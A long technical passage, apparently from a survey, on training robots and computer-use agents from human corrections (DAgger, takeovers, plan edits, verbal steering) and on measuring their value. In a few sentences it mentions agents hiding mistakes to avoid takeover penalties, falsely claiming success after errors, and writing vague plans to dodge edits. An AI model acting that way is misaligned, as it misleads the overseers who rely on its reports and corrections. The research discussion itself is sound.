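Their alternative, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the states that the learner reaches. A label here is the action the expert would choose in a given state. The method works like this:

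1. Record the expert and train a first policy.
2. Let the policy run and make its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

The data now include a car at the edge of the road, with the label "steer back". After enough rounds, the best policy satisfies, apart from a constant:

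J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε refers to the states that the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert does everything afterwards. If the expert could always get the car back to normal within about three steps, u would be about 3. With ε at 0.001, the limits on the extra cost are:

| Steps in the task | Copying, T²ε | DAgger, uTε |
| --- | --- | --- |
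| 50 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.6 |

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit for copying but only doubles it for DAgger. The table somewhat understates DAgger's limit, because ε will probably be higher on the learner's states, which are more varied than the expert's. Even if ε were five times higher, DAgger's limit for 100 steps would be 1.5, compared with 10 for copying.

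DAgger's advantage depends on the robot being able to recover from its mistakes. If it drops and breaks a glass, no later action can repair it, so one mistake can spoil the rest of the task. u can then be as large as T, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

### Turning takeovers into labels

DAgger requires the expert to name the right action without being fully in control, which is awkward for a human driver. If she turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, she can't judge how far to turn it. If control keeps switching between her and the policy, the car seems to respond late, and she may start to steer differently.

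Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, used takeovers instead. "HG" stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when control changes hands. The policy drives until she thinks it has got into danger. She then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The new training data from round i are:

D_i = {(o_t, a_t) : the person is in control at time t}

Each pair consists of the policy's observation, o_t, and the person's action, a_t. The person may have seen more than the policy could, so some of her actions may be hard for the policy to learn from its observations.

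Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Across five layouts, the policy trained by copying had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that the tests involved little driving and show only that the method deserves more real-world testing. In a simulator, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

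Robots can also learn from when a person takes over. Kelly and colleagues used a group of neural networks as the policy and recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover. From this they calculated a threshold for "doubt". In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. A robot could use such a threshold to decide when to ask for help.

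But takeover labels start only when the person takes control. Suppose a car drifts towards a parked van, and the driver notices and steers away two seconds later. The data show how to escape from a near miss but don't mark the drift as wrong. A policy trained on enough such data could learn to drift and recover repeatedly.

The labels also leave out the reason for the error. The car may have misjudged the distance to the van, picked the wrong gap or steered too little, and the driver's rescue would look much the same in all three cases. Similarly, the traveller who picks 6 July from the calendar without mentioning the date format corrects the date but doesn't explain the error.

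### Checking subgoals before actions

Labelling subgoals can show whether the robot chose the wrong subgoal or carried out the right one badly. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses this distinction to reduce the expert's work. After each run, the expert checks whether the whole task succeeded, and does nothing more if it did. If it failed, she labels the right subgoal at each point where the learner had to choose one.

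She then goes through the run in order. As long as the learner's subgoals match hers, she checks only whether it reached them. When she finds a correct subgoal that the learner failed to reach, she labels the actions for that subgoal and stops. If she finds a wrong subgoal first, she labels no actions, since the learner should not have attempted that subgoal.

Suppose a task has H subgoals of L actions each, a label costs 1 per subgoal or action, and a check also costs 1. For a failed run, after the check of the whole task, the costs are:

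- H × L to label every action
- at most H + H + L to label the subgoals, check them and label the actions for one of them

Checking subgoals first saves effort on long tasks that divide into many substantial parts, but not on short ones. With ten subgoals of ten actions each, it takes at most 30 units of effort instead of 100, and with 100 subgoals of 100 actions each, 300 instead of 10,000. But with two subgoals of three actions each, it can take 7 instead of 6.

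Le and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of 16 rooms with patches of lava, where a subgoal was to enter the next room in a given direction. The learner approached 100% success within 1,000 runs and needed only a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger used. It needed most of those labels early on. Once it could cross a room reliably, the expert mainly corrected its choice of room.

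The saving depends on subgoals being quick to check. The expert can see at a glance whether a robot has reached the elevator, but not whether it scraped the wall on the way. If the expert has to watch every movement to judge a subgoal, checking it takes nearly as much work as labelling.

In a second experiment, on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the expert labelled only subgoals, such as fetching a key before going to a door, and the learner practised the movements by reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues point out that the expert did not need to be able to play the game. This arrangement could suit an operator who still has good judgement but has lost her manual skills.

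### Corrections in words

In 2024, two groups trained robots on corrections that people spoke or typed. One group, Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, built *RT-H*, a robot model that first chooses a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", and then works out the exact movement from the phrase, the task and the camera image. A person who sees the robot going wrong can type a different phrase, which replaces g with g′ in the notation used earlier. These phrases describe a motion instead of a result, so they are about as close to a takeover as a goal-level correction can get.

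Belkhale and colleagues compared training on these phrases with training on takeovers. They collected 30 successful corrected runs for each of eight kitchen tasks, such as opening a pistachio jar. For the takeovers, the robot ran RT-2, an earlier model that predicts movements directly from the task, and a person took control of the arm with virtual reality equipment.

| | RT-H, corrected with phrases | RT-2, corrected by takeover |
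| --- | --- | --- |
| Success before training on corrections | 40% | 25% |
| Success afterwards | 63% | 13% |

The final gap is 50 percentage points, but 15 of those existed before any corrections, so Belkhale and colleagues compare the changes instead. Performance rose 23 points with phrase corrections and fell 12 with takeovers. They suspect takeovers hurt because the person's movements differed too much from those RT-2 had learned, and because one round of 30 runs per task was too little data. After a phrase correction, the robot still moves in its usual way, so the model has less to relearn.

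The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn more from a few phrase corrections than from a few takeovers. It doesn't show that takeovers are bad training data in general, because the two models differed and more takeovers might have reversed the loss. Training on phrase corrections also made the robot worse at putting an oatmeal packet in a bowl, because it often grasped the packet and then kept choosing "close gripper", a fault that the phrase made easy to see.

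In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) allowed freer instructions, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". Their two-armed robot had a high-level policy that chose an instruction every four seconds and a low-level policy that carried it out. A person could say "stop" and give a different instruction. The researchers then trained only the high-level policy on these corrections, which amounts to HG-DAgger with instructions in place of movements. They also saved the two seconds before each interruption, to partly make up for the person's delay in noticing the error and reacting.

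The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to the success rate at different stages of each task:

| Task | With a person correcting live | Alone, after training on corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packing three items into a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
| Making trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

With 20 trials per test, a gain of 15 percentage points is only three more successes, but the gains appear in all three tasks. The corrections also persisted after training, when the robot began generating the instruction "open the gripper wider" itself before trying again.

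The people who gave the corrections had no background in robotics and did not have to control the arms. However, operators had already done the laborious part by teleoperating the arms to demonstrate a large range of skills, including small adjustments, while saying aloud what they were doing. When the researchers saw the robot fail in a way that a small adjustment could have fixed, they added demonstrations of that adjustment. The bag task alone had about 1,200 distinct instructions.

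### Steering a robot without retraining it

Many newer systems let a person change what a robot does on the spot, without retraining it. Researchers call this inference-time steering because it happens while the model is running. An early example is *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which the policy can generate many possible movements and favours those that fit the person's input. *Robotic helper making mistakes?*, from MIT EECS, explains that if a robot misses a bowl in the sink, the person can point to the bowl on a screen, trace a path to it or nudge the arm.

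Simply pushing the arm into place could make matters worse, because it might put the robot in a state that its training did not cover, which is also why copying fails. Wang and colleagues therefore tested six ways to follow the person's wishes while keeping the robot's movements similar to those in its training, and chose the one that best balanced the two.

Since then, researchers have applied steering to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) insert a person's simple input into the codes the model uses to represent movements. This raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% when the robot had to put an object in a drawer and close it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% when it had to swap objects. A person was steering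 in both tasks, so these gains don't show how well the robot would do alone.

*RoboPrompt* (2026) turns occasional human guidance into a rough draft of a movement, which the robot's policy then refines. A setting controls how much the draft influences the final movement, much like the weight λ in blended control. The person doesn't need to be skilled at teleoperating the arm, a requirement that was a drawback of collecting takeovers.

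A robot that accepts several kinds of instruction is easier to correct. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), another AI model supervises the robot and can give it a subtask, a motion or a point to move to. In one example, the robot mistakes a mushroom for a hammer. If the supervisor can only give subtasks, it can tell the robot to drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer, but the robot reaches for the mushroom again. The motion command "Move up and right" would get it to the hammer. The traveller who repeats "Set the departure date to 6 July" has the same problem.

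Steering leaves the policy unchanged, so the robot may well make the same mistake next time. Developers can save the steered runs and train on them, but learning directly from people's words during everyday use remains difficult. *ReSteer* (2026), which examines how training data affect a robot's ability to follow changed instructions, lists such direct learning as future work.

### Takeovers combined with practice

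*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes takeovers part of a larger training method. The robots fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Some runs are fully autonomous, while in others an expert watches and can take over. A person marks each run as a success or failure.

The researchers then train a second model, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. They use it to score the robot's actions. Each step costs 1, so if the robot should need 300 more steps, the value V is −300. The advantage A of what it does over the next N steps is:

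A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a robot is expected to need 300 more steps to finish a task. If it takes 50 steps and then needs 230 more, its advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, meaning it is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If it instead fumbles the coffee filter during those 50 steps and then needs 400 more, its advantage is −50 − 400 + 300 = −150. Each action in the training data is marked positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and developers then run it with the marker set to positive.

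This fills one of the gaps in HG-DAgger. A fall in value can show roughly when a run started to go wrong, even if the person took over later or not at all, but it doesn't show why. The method also doesn't penalize takeovers, because a penalty could teach a robot to hide its mistakes. But a rescued run can still end in success, so the value function may assign too high a value to the moments before the rescue.

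Amin and colleagues always mark a takeover's actions as positive because they assume experts correct the robot well. They accept that this isn't quite true, since taking over disrupts the run, experts are inconsistent, and corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They therefore use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and let the robot improve the rest through practice.

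On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. These gains come from practice and takeovers together, so they don't measure the effect of takeovers alone. But they do show that training that includes takeovers can succeed, even though RT-2's performance declined after 30 runs per task.

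The π∗0.6 model also generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it generates movements. The positive or negative marker comes after the subtask in the training data, so it affects which movements the model learns but not which subtasks. To learn which subtask to generate, the model would need separate training on subtask corrections.

### Motional's path plans

Driverless car companies already collect subgoal corrections as they operate. Motional wrote to Senator Markey that the paths its remote staff approve or suggest, combined with data from the car, "can become high-confidence training data" that reduces the need for help and benefits the whole fleet.

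Each such record pairs a situation with the path a person preferred, which is the kind of data a high-level policy needs to learn from. The car then tries to drive the path, so the company can also see whether it worked. Suggested paths are probably more informative than approvals, because a person may approve a plausible path without considering alternatives. Motional has not published how much its cars have learned this way. It credits the fall in requests about static obstacles to better lane changing and avoidance, without saying whether reviewed paths contributed.

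### When the robot lacks the skill

Telling a robot what to do next cannot give it a low-level skill that it lacks. In *Yell At Your Robot*, a person correcting the robot live was close to an ideal high-level policy, yet the robot still failed often. Shi, Hu and colleagues conclude that further progress must come from improving the low-level policy.

Instructions can still help with a skill that is merely unreliable. If a grasp works 60% of the time and a failed attempt does no harm, telling the robot to try up to three times raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the grasp never works, more attempts won't help. More detailed instructions may help if the robot can combine smaller movements it has already learned, but giving them may take a person longer than moving the arm herself. Belkhale and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when the robot overshot after being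 told to move left.

*Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that most steering methods are limited because they assume the robot can already produce a workable movement and only has trouble choosing it. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) likewise objects that sketches and clicks only select among the movements a policy already tends to produce.

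A missing skill therefore calls for a takeover, a new demonstration or practice. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* describes a robot that tries to tell these cases apart. It acts when it is confident, asks a question in words when the task is ambiguous, and asks a person to take over when it judges its low-level policy incapable. It later trains on what the person did. The researchers set its confidence thresholds with a statistical method that limits how often it chooses wrongly, but that limit is only dependable in situations similar to those used to set the thresholds. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot might ask which cup the person wants when its real problem is that it can't pick up either.

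## Training computer-use agents on each kind of correction

Developers can train a computer-use agent on a correction with either of two aims. They may want the agent to act well on the next correction it receives, or they may want it not to need this one again. The aims differ in what the agent knows when it chooses an action. Let s be the state and c a correction, such as the message "This site puts the month first". For the first aim, the agent has to choose well when it can see the correction:

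π(a | s, c)

For the second, it has to choose well without it:

π(a | s)

An agent can learn to follow corrections without learning to avoid its past mistakes, or the reverse. A travel-booking agent trained only to follow corrections may use the calendar whenever its user mentions the date format, but type 06/07 whenever she doesn't. If it is trained only to avoid past mistakes, it may handle dates well but keep booking a flight after she has asked for a train.

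To train an agent to follow corrections, developers need tasks in which somebody corrects it partway through. Zou and colleagues had a language model write such corrections for their test of web agents. The model split a complete request into an opening request and a later message that added a detail, fixed a mistake or withdrew a requirement. The two parts together meant the same as the original, so the right answer didn't change and was easy to check. Developers could produce training tasks this way, but the test doesn't show whether that would work, and an agent trained on them might learn to expect clearer messages than people send.

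Recordings of real users would be more realistic. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using desktop agents, reports that many failures occurred when an agent kept going instead of pausing, asking or adapting to a correction. It proposes turning its recordings into training data, but this has not yet been done.

### What to record

Suppose the user sees flights for 7 June and corrects the travel agent. Her correction leaves one of these records:

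| | Plan edit | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State when she steps in | Request for 6 July, 06/07 in the date field, flights for 7 June on screen | The same |
| What she replaces | The next step, "Choose an outbound flight" | The agent's next clicks |
| What she supplies | "Search again, picking 6 July from the calendar" | Opens the calendar, clicks 6 July, clicks "Search" |
| Reason | "This site puts the month first" | Usually none |
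| State afterwards | Whatever the agent reaches by following the new step | Flights for 6 July on screen when she hands back control |

In some takeovers, the person finishes the task and never hands control back to the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* identified a group of users who stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to keep control.

Like a robot's takeover data, both records start after the mistake, so without changes the agent can learn from them only how to recover. To teach it to avoid the mistake, someone has to trace the error back to the empty date field and create a training example that starts there, with the calendar as the right choice.

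Xiaomi's annotators do this for an agent that operates phone apps, according to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026). They replay a failed run, find the first important mistake, and supply the right action and a short reason. They leave the later mistakes alone, since most of them follow from the first. Each record contains:

- the instruction, the screenshot and the earlier actions
- the number of the wrong step, the agent's action and the type of error
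- the corrected action, the annotator's reason and the result of a quality check

Xiaomi trains the agent to choose the corrected action at that step. It also keeps the wrong action, so that other examples can start from the resulting state and show how to recover. *SecAgent* (2026), which describes another phone agent, discards every step after the first wrong action. This is simpler, but it loses steps that could teach the agent to recover.

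### Learning from an edited plan

The simplest way to learn from an edit is to imitate the new step. Training adjusts the agent to reduce a number called the loss:

L_imitate = −log π_H(g′ | s)

Here π_H(g′ | s) is the probability that the agent's high-level policy writes the new step g′ in state s, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7 as that probability rises from 10% to 50%. If the user gave a reason, developers can put it before the step in the training text, so the agent learns to consider the date format before it decides what to do.

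Imitation assumes that the new step is good, but a user may fix the date and overlook another fault. A preference pair assumes only that the new step is better than the old one, g:

L_prefer = −log σ(β · [log(π_H(g′ | s) / π_ref(g′ | s)) − log(π_H(g | s) / π_ref(g | s))])

π_ref is the agent's policy before this training, and β is a positive number that controls how closely the new policy stays to it. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

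At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, making the new step twice as likely and the old one half as likely reduces the loss to 0.22. But the loss falls further, to 0.18, if the new step becomes half as likely and the old one a tenth as likely, so the agent may learn to write neither. If the user only repeats "Find outbound flights for 6 July", g and g′ are identical, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the agent learns nothing.

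Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared the two losses on emails and summaries. The "user" was a language model with hidden preferences. In one version it fixed everything it disliked, and in the other it fixed only some things. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to change after training, relative to the length of the agent's text, so lower is better:

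| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation helped a lot when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial. Using both losses was by far the best method for summaries, but it was no better than preference pairs for emails. The experiment involved no plans or real users, so it is only indirect evidence about plan edits.

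Misra and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a method that penalises the agent for the size of each edit. Like a penalty for interventions, this could backfire, because an agent could avoid edits by writing plans too vague to correct.

### Edits that do not correct a mistake

Imitation and preference pairs both mislead the agent if the step the user corrected was right at the time. Suppose a user asks for a flight, sees the fares and decides to take a train instead. If the training record pairs her original request with the new step, the agent learns to search for trains when users ask for flights.

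People intervene for many reasons. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants edited messages in a team of agents 24 times. Fourteen edits added more specific instructions, five simplified the instructions, and five changed the goal of the plan. Participants made edits partly to see what the agents would have done with a different plan. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, users sometimes stepped in because they had left something out of their request. For instance, a person who had asked for toothpaste might think of the brand they wanted only when they saw the agent choose another one.

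A developer can ask whether the new step would have been right given only what the agent knew, or could have found out, at the time. The date correction passes this test because the agent could have checked the format. The switch to a train fails because it depended on the user's new request. It is still a good example of following a correction if the agent sees that request during training, but it should not teach the agent to choose trains unasked.

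The user's choice of toothpaste brand applies only to her, so it belongs in her agent's notes and not in a model that everyone uses. *DoubleAgents* (2025) takes this approach with plan edits, prompting a language model to summarise what the user changed and in what circumstances. An interface could also ask, "Was this a mistake, or did you change your mind?" Users could answer with one click, and developers would not have to guess at something they might otherwise get wrong, but users would probably tire of the question if it appeared after every edit.

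### Learning from a takeover

For a takeover, the agent can imitate the person's actions:

L_takeover = −Σ_t w_t · log π(a_t | s_t)

The sum covers every step t of the run, including the agent's steps before the person took over. At step t, s_t is the state, a_t is the action, and w_t is a weight. Developers give the person's actions a weight of 1. They can "mask" the faulty steps before the takeover by giving them a weight of 0, or give them a small weight if they don't know where the fault began. The agent still sees the masked steps as part of its history but does not learn to repeat them. Without the mask, the travel agent would learn to type 06/07 and then correct it.

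Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the effect of masking. Their agents fixed bugs in software, and a stronger model took over at a random point within the first 30 steps and finished the job. The researchers kept only the runs whose code passed all the tests. Here is the share of benchmark problems that the agents then solved alone:

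| Training | Agent with 7 billion parameters | Agent with 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on takeovers | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Agent's own steps masked | 17% | 40% |
| Nothing masked | 17% | 31.8% |
| Masked, but with repetitive runs left in | 11% | 36.4% |

The two agents were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so figures can be compared only within a column. Masking made no difference to the smaller agent, but the larger one lost nearly all the benefit without it. Training on repetitive runs also did harm, even though their code had passed the tests, so a successful run can still include steps that aren't worth copying. The best training data for the larger agent combined 961 takeovers with 2,000 complete demonstrations by the stronger model, while 3,000 demonstrations without takeovers gave 36%.

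There is some evidence that agents learn more when a teacher hands control back during a task than when it takes over until the end. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents by passing control back and forth between the agent and a teacher model, which also gave the right action at every step. Agents of two sizes solved 27.3% and 29.8% of problems, almost 4 percentage points more than with the best of the other training methods. When the teacher took over once and finished the task, the agents did only about as well as with that other method.

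Xiaomi's phone agent learns from short takeovers too. A teacher model scores each of the agent's steps. If the score stays low for several steps in a row, the teacher takes over for a limited number of steps and then returns control. The finished agent completed 72% of 100 tasks on real phones. But its training also included ordinary demonstrations and a lot of practice, so this result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

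In all these cases a model took over, and it could do so thousands of times. A human takeover costs far more, and it starts when the person notices a problem rather than at random or when a score drops. ByteDance used human corrections to train its computer-use agent, UI-TARS. An earlier version, described in *UI-TARS* (2025), learned from mistakes that annotators had corrected in finished runs. For UI-TARS-2, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), annotators watched the agent work and either accepted each proposed action or replaced it with a better one and their reasoning. If the annotator catches a wrong action, the agent never carries it out, so there is no faulty stretch to mask. But the annotator has to check every step, which few ordinary users would do.

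### The missing reason

If the user doesn't explain their clicks, the agent may learn the useful lesson that picking a date from a calendar is safer than typing it, or it may learn only that this user likes calendars.

A developer could have a model write the missing reason. *UI-Mate* (2026) does this for recordings of people at work, keeping the recorded actions fixed and rejecting any reasoning that doesn't match them. This check can catch a reason that contradicts the actions, but not a plausible wrong one, such as "The user now wants to travel a month later". The UI-TARS-2 team tried adding reasons to recordings afterwards and found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what people had been thinking, so they asked annotators to think aloud while they worked.

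A person's clicks may also differ a lot from what the agent would do. This is one suspected reason takeovers made a robot worse in an earlier experiment. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) has a teacher model find where a web agent's run went wrong and rewrite the rest in the agent's own style. Developers could try rewriting human takeovers the same way, but this is untested.

### Working out the subgoal afterwards

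A takeover could also improve the agent's choice of subgoals if a model first worked out what the person was trying to do. Let ĝ be the subgoal that best explains the takeover:

ĝ = the g that maximises p(g | s_start, a_1 … a_k, s_end)

L_subgoal = −log π_H(ĝ | s_start)

Here s_start and s_end are the states when the person took over and handed back control, a_1 to a_k are the person's actions, and p is the model's estimate of each subgoal's probability. The second line trains the agent to choose ĝ itself.

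Developers already label agents' runs in similar ways. In *OS-Genesis* (2024), a model takes the screens from before and after an action and writes an instruction that the action would fulfil, then a broader task that the instruction could serve. *AgentBrew* (2026) first discards the agent's own reasoning, since the agent may have claimed success when the software returned an error. It then infers what the run accomplished and gives more weight to the actions that contributed. *AgentHER* (2026) accepts an inferred goal only if the record supports every factual claim in it and two model judges are both confident that the run achieved it.

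Applying these methods to human takeovers is an untested proposal. In the date example, the obvious explanation for the user's clicks is "Set the departure date to 6 July". That is accurate and would pass AgentHER's checks, but it was already the agent's subgoal, so training on it would change very little. To arrive at "Use the calendar, because this site puts the month first", the model would have to compare the takeover with the failed attempt before it.

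A developer could also train the agent on the failed attempt by relabeling the faulty steps with the goal of searching for flights on 7 June. Typing 06/07 is the right way to enter that date on this site, so the relabeled steps are a correct example of its date format and no longer need a mask.

### Learning from what users write

Agents can also learn from the messages that users send after a mistake. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely a model's answer was before and after the model sees the user's next message, o:

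A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the i-th piece of the answer (a word or part of one), and y_<i is everything before that piece. Training makes a piece more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the travel agent typed 06/07 with a probability of 0.8, and the message "The month comes first here" would have lowered that to 0.05. A_i is then about −2.8, so training discourages typing 06/07 even without such a message.

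Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a chat model on 14,000 real conversations, and its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Messages unrelated to the answer had almost no effect, but a change of mind is related to the answer. If the user asks for 6 July and then writes "Actually, make it 8 July", the agent's choice of 6 July becomes less likely in hindsight, and training may penalise the agent for following the original request.

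Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, combine this kind of comparison with an overall score. A judge model reads the user's reply and rates the agent's last action +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, which takes the place of o. The total loss adds the two signals:

L = w_score · L_score + w_hint · L_hint

The weights w_score and w_hint are both 1 by default. Scores are available more often, while hints contain more information. The researchers limit how far any one hint can shift the model, because extreme values made training unstable.

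The experiments used simulated users with simple preferences, such as a student who wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists. They measured how many sessions it took before the agent met these preferences without being told. When three users shared one model, the combined method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two programs that only store notes about the user took 14.5 and 14.9. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and the note-taking programs took 15.1. Notes are much easier to inspect and delete than changes to a model, so they seem the better choice for a single user.

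Neither study trained a computer-use agent on corrections from real users. Wang and colleagues trained a desktop agent, but its feedback came from changes on the screen. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes that deployed models should learn continuously from their users, but its experiments trained models on a fixed set of conversations instead.

A plan edit with a written reason would fit these methods well, because the reason could serve as the hint. Someone would have to describe a silent takeover in words before it could be used this way, and neither use has been tested.

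### Private data, rare corrections and changing websites

Takeover recordings can contain passwords, card numbers and anything else on the screen. Xiaomi removes account names, phone numbers and order numbers from its logs before annotators see them, but a screenshot of an inbox or a bank page may reveal much more. A plan edit is shorter and easier to check, though it can still be private, as when a user adds a clinic's address.

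When a person takes over to log in, the agent needs to learn to hand over control at that point, not what the person typed. Xiaomi trains its agent to hand over in this way when it meets a CAPTCHA. Developers can therefore keep the record of when the handover happened and delete the rest of the takeover. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that developers need users' consent, and that users could deliberately teach a model to behave badly.

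Most people also correct an agent too rarely to train it alone. Someone who books two trips a month and corrects the agent on one in five makes about five corrections a year. Wang and colleagues updated their model after every 16 samples, and this person would take more than three years to make 16 corrections. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports a similar shortage of data for training models to predict when people would step in. The group who tended to keep control supplied only 11 examples of stepping in, and a model trained on more active users predicted that group's behaviour better than one trained specially for it.

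Developers can pool corrections from many users if the corrections concern a website and not a person's tastes. To guard against mistakes and sabotage, they could use a correction only after several users have independently made it, or after testing it on the site themselves.

Corrections can become outdated when websites change. A click recorded as a screen position becomes useless when the calendar moves, so it is better to record the button's name as well. An instruction such as "This site puts the month first" still works after a layout change but becomes harmful if the site starts putting the day first. Developers should date each correction, retest it periodically, and remove it from the training data when it stops working. An agent that has learned the old format will need new examples to unlearn it.

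## Measuring which kind of correction works better

A benchmark that checks only the final booking can score takeover higher than editing the plan because the user does the agent's job. If the traveller notices the wrong date, takes the mouse and books both flights herself, the benchmark counts a success. If she instead edits the plan in ten seconds and the agent then gets the return date wrong, the benchmark counts a failure, even though her edit fixed the outbound flight.

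Raw task success depends on both the person's skill and the agent's. CowPilot's testers, for example, performed nearly half the steps themselves when working with the weaker of its two models, so the high success rate of person and agent together mostly reflects how well people can use websites.

### Separating the person's skill from the agent's

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, tried to separate the two. They paired 93 freelance professionals with randomly chosen agents for 386 sessions, covering 165 tasks from the professionals' own lines of work. They treated each score y, out of 100, as a sum:

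y = s_A + s_H + ε

Here s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the person's skill at working with agents, and ε is chance. If the same person scores 80 with one agent and 70 with another, the model attributes most of the difference to the agents. With enough overlap in who works with which agent, it can estimate the skill of each person and each agent.

The ranking of agents changed when people were involved. Of three agents that run in a text terminal, Google's Gemini CLI scored highest alone (79.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code scored lowest (77.2). With people, Claude Code scored highest (74.8) and Gemini CLI lowest (69.6). People in the top quarter for estimated skill, working with an agent, beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for people in the bottom quarter. This gap is partly circular because the skill estimates come from the same sessions.

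A study of corrections could add a term m for the kind of correction:

y = s_A + s_H + m + ε

But this sum assumes that each kind of correction helps everyone equally. Takeover probably helps an expert more than a beginner, so researchers should also estimate m separately for each group.

### Five better measures

The first measure is the success gained per minute of human time:

gain = (P_corrected − P_alone) / t

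P_corrected and P_alone are the success rates with and without corrections, and t is the average time a person spends per task, including watching the agent and working out what went wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time alone. Plan edits raise this to 70% and take three minutes, while takeovers raise it to 90% and take ten. Plan edits therefore gain 10 percentage points per minute, and takeovers gain 5. If the person could do the whole task herself in six minutes with 95% success, she would gain about 9 points per minute, which is more than she would gain from takeovers.

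Researchers should report the success rate beside this ratio, because a method that fixes only the quickest errors could have the best ratio. They should also check success in more than one way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a customer-service test in which people judged 71% of the conversations that failed an automatic check to be successful. The check may have been too strict, or people may have missed mistakes, such as the agent changing the wrong order.

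A second measure is the share of errors caught in time:

caught = errors corrected before harm / all errors

Researchers have to define harm in advance, for example as paying for the wrong flight. They also have to count the errors nobody noticed, which is easiest if they planted the errors themselves.

Corrections can also do damage:

new errors = good runs spoiled by a correction / all good runs

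*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) shows how to measure how well messages correct an agent. The researchers replayed a recorded run up to a chosen step, inserted a message and let the agent finish. If the original run had succeeded, the message could only leave the score unchanged or lower it. All four steering methods they tried lowered the average score of successful runs. An agent can also fail a second attempt by chance, so a fair test should include replays with no message.

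Persistence within the task is the share of later opportunities in which the agent applies the correction:

persistence = later steps that follow the correction / later steps where it applies

The traveller's correction has one such opportunity, the return date. If she enters both dates herself, her takeover leaves none, so it should get no persistence score rather than a perfect one.

The last measure is later success without help:

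later gain = P(new task, after learning from corrections) − P(new task, without them)

The new task should contain the same trap in a different place, such as another website that puts the month first in dates. Otherwise the agent may succeed only because it has memorised one page.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends similar metrics for evaluating oversight and adds cognitive load, which researchers can measure by asking people to rate their workload.

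When researchers examine single runs, they also need a rule for when to credit a correction. *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), in which one AI supervises another, credits the supervisor only if it identifies a concrete problem, the worker follows its direction, and the worker then succeeds by that route. Under this strict rule, supervision helped in only 2.3% of successful runs with one underlying model and 10.6% with another, and never on easy tasks. Assigning runs to conditions at random avoids these case-by-case judgements, because the difference in success rates between conditions measures the corrections' overall effect.

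### What existing benchmarks found

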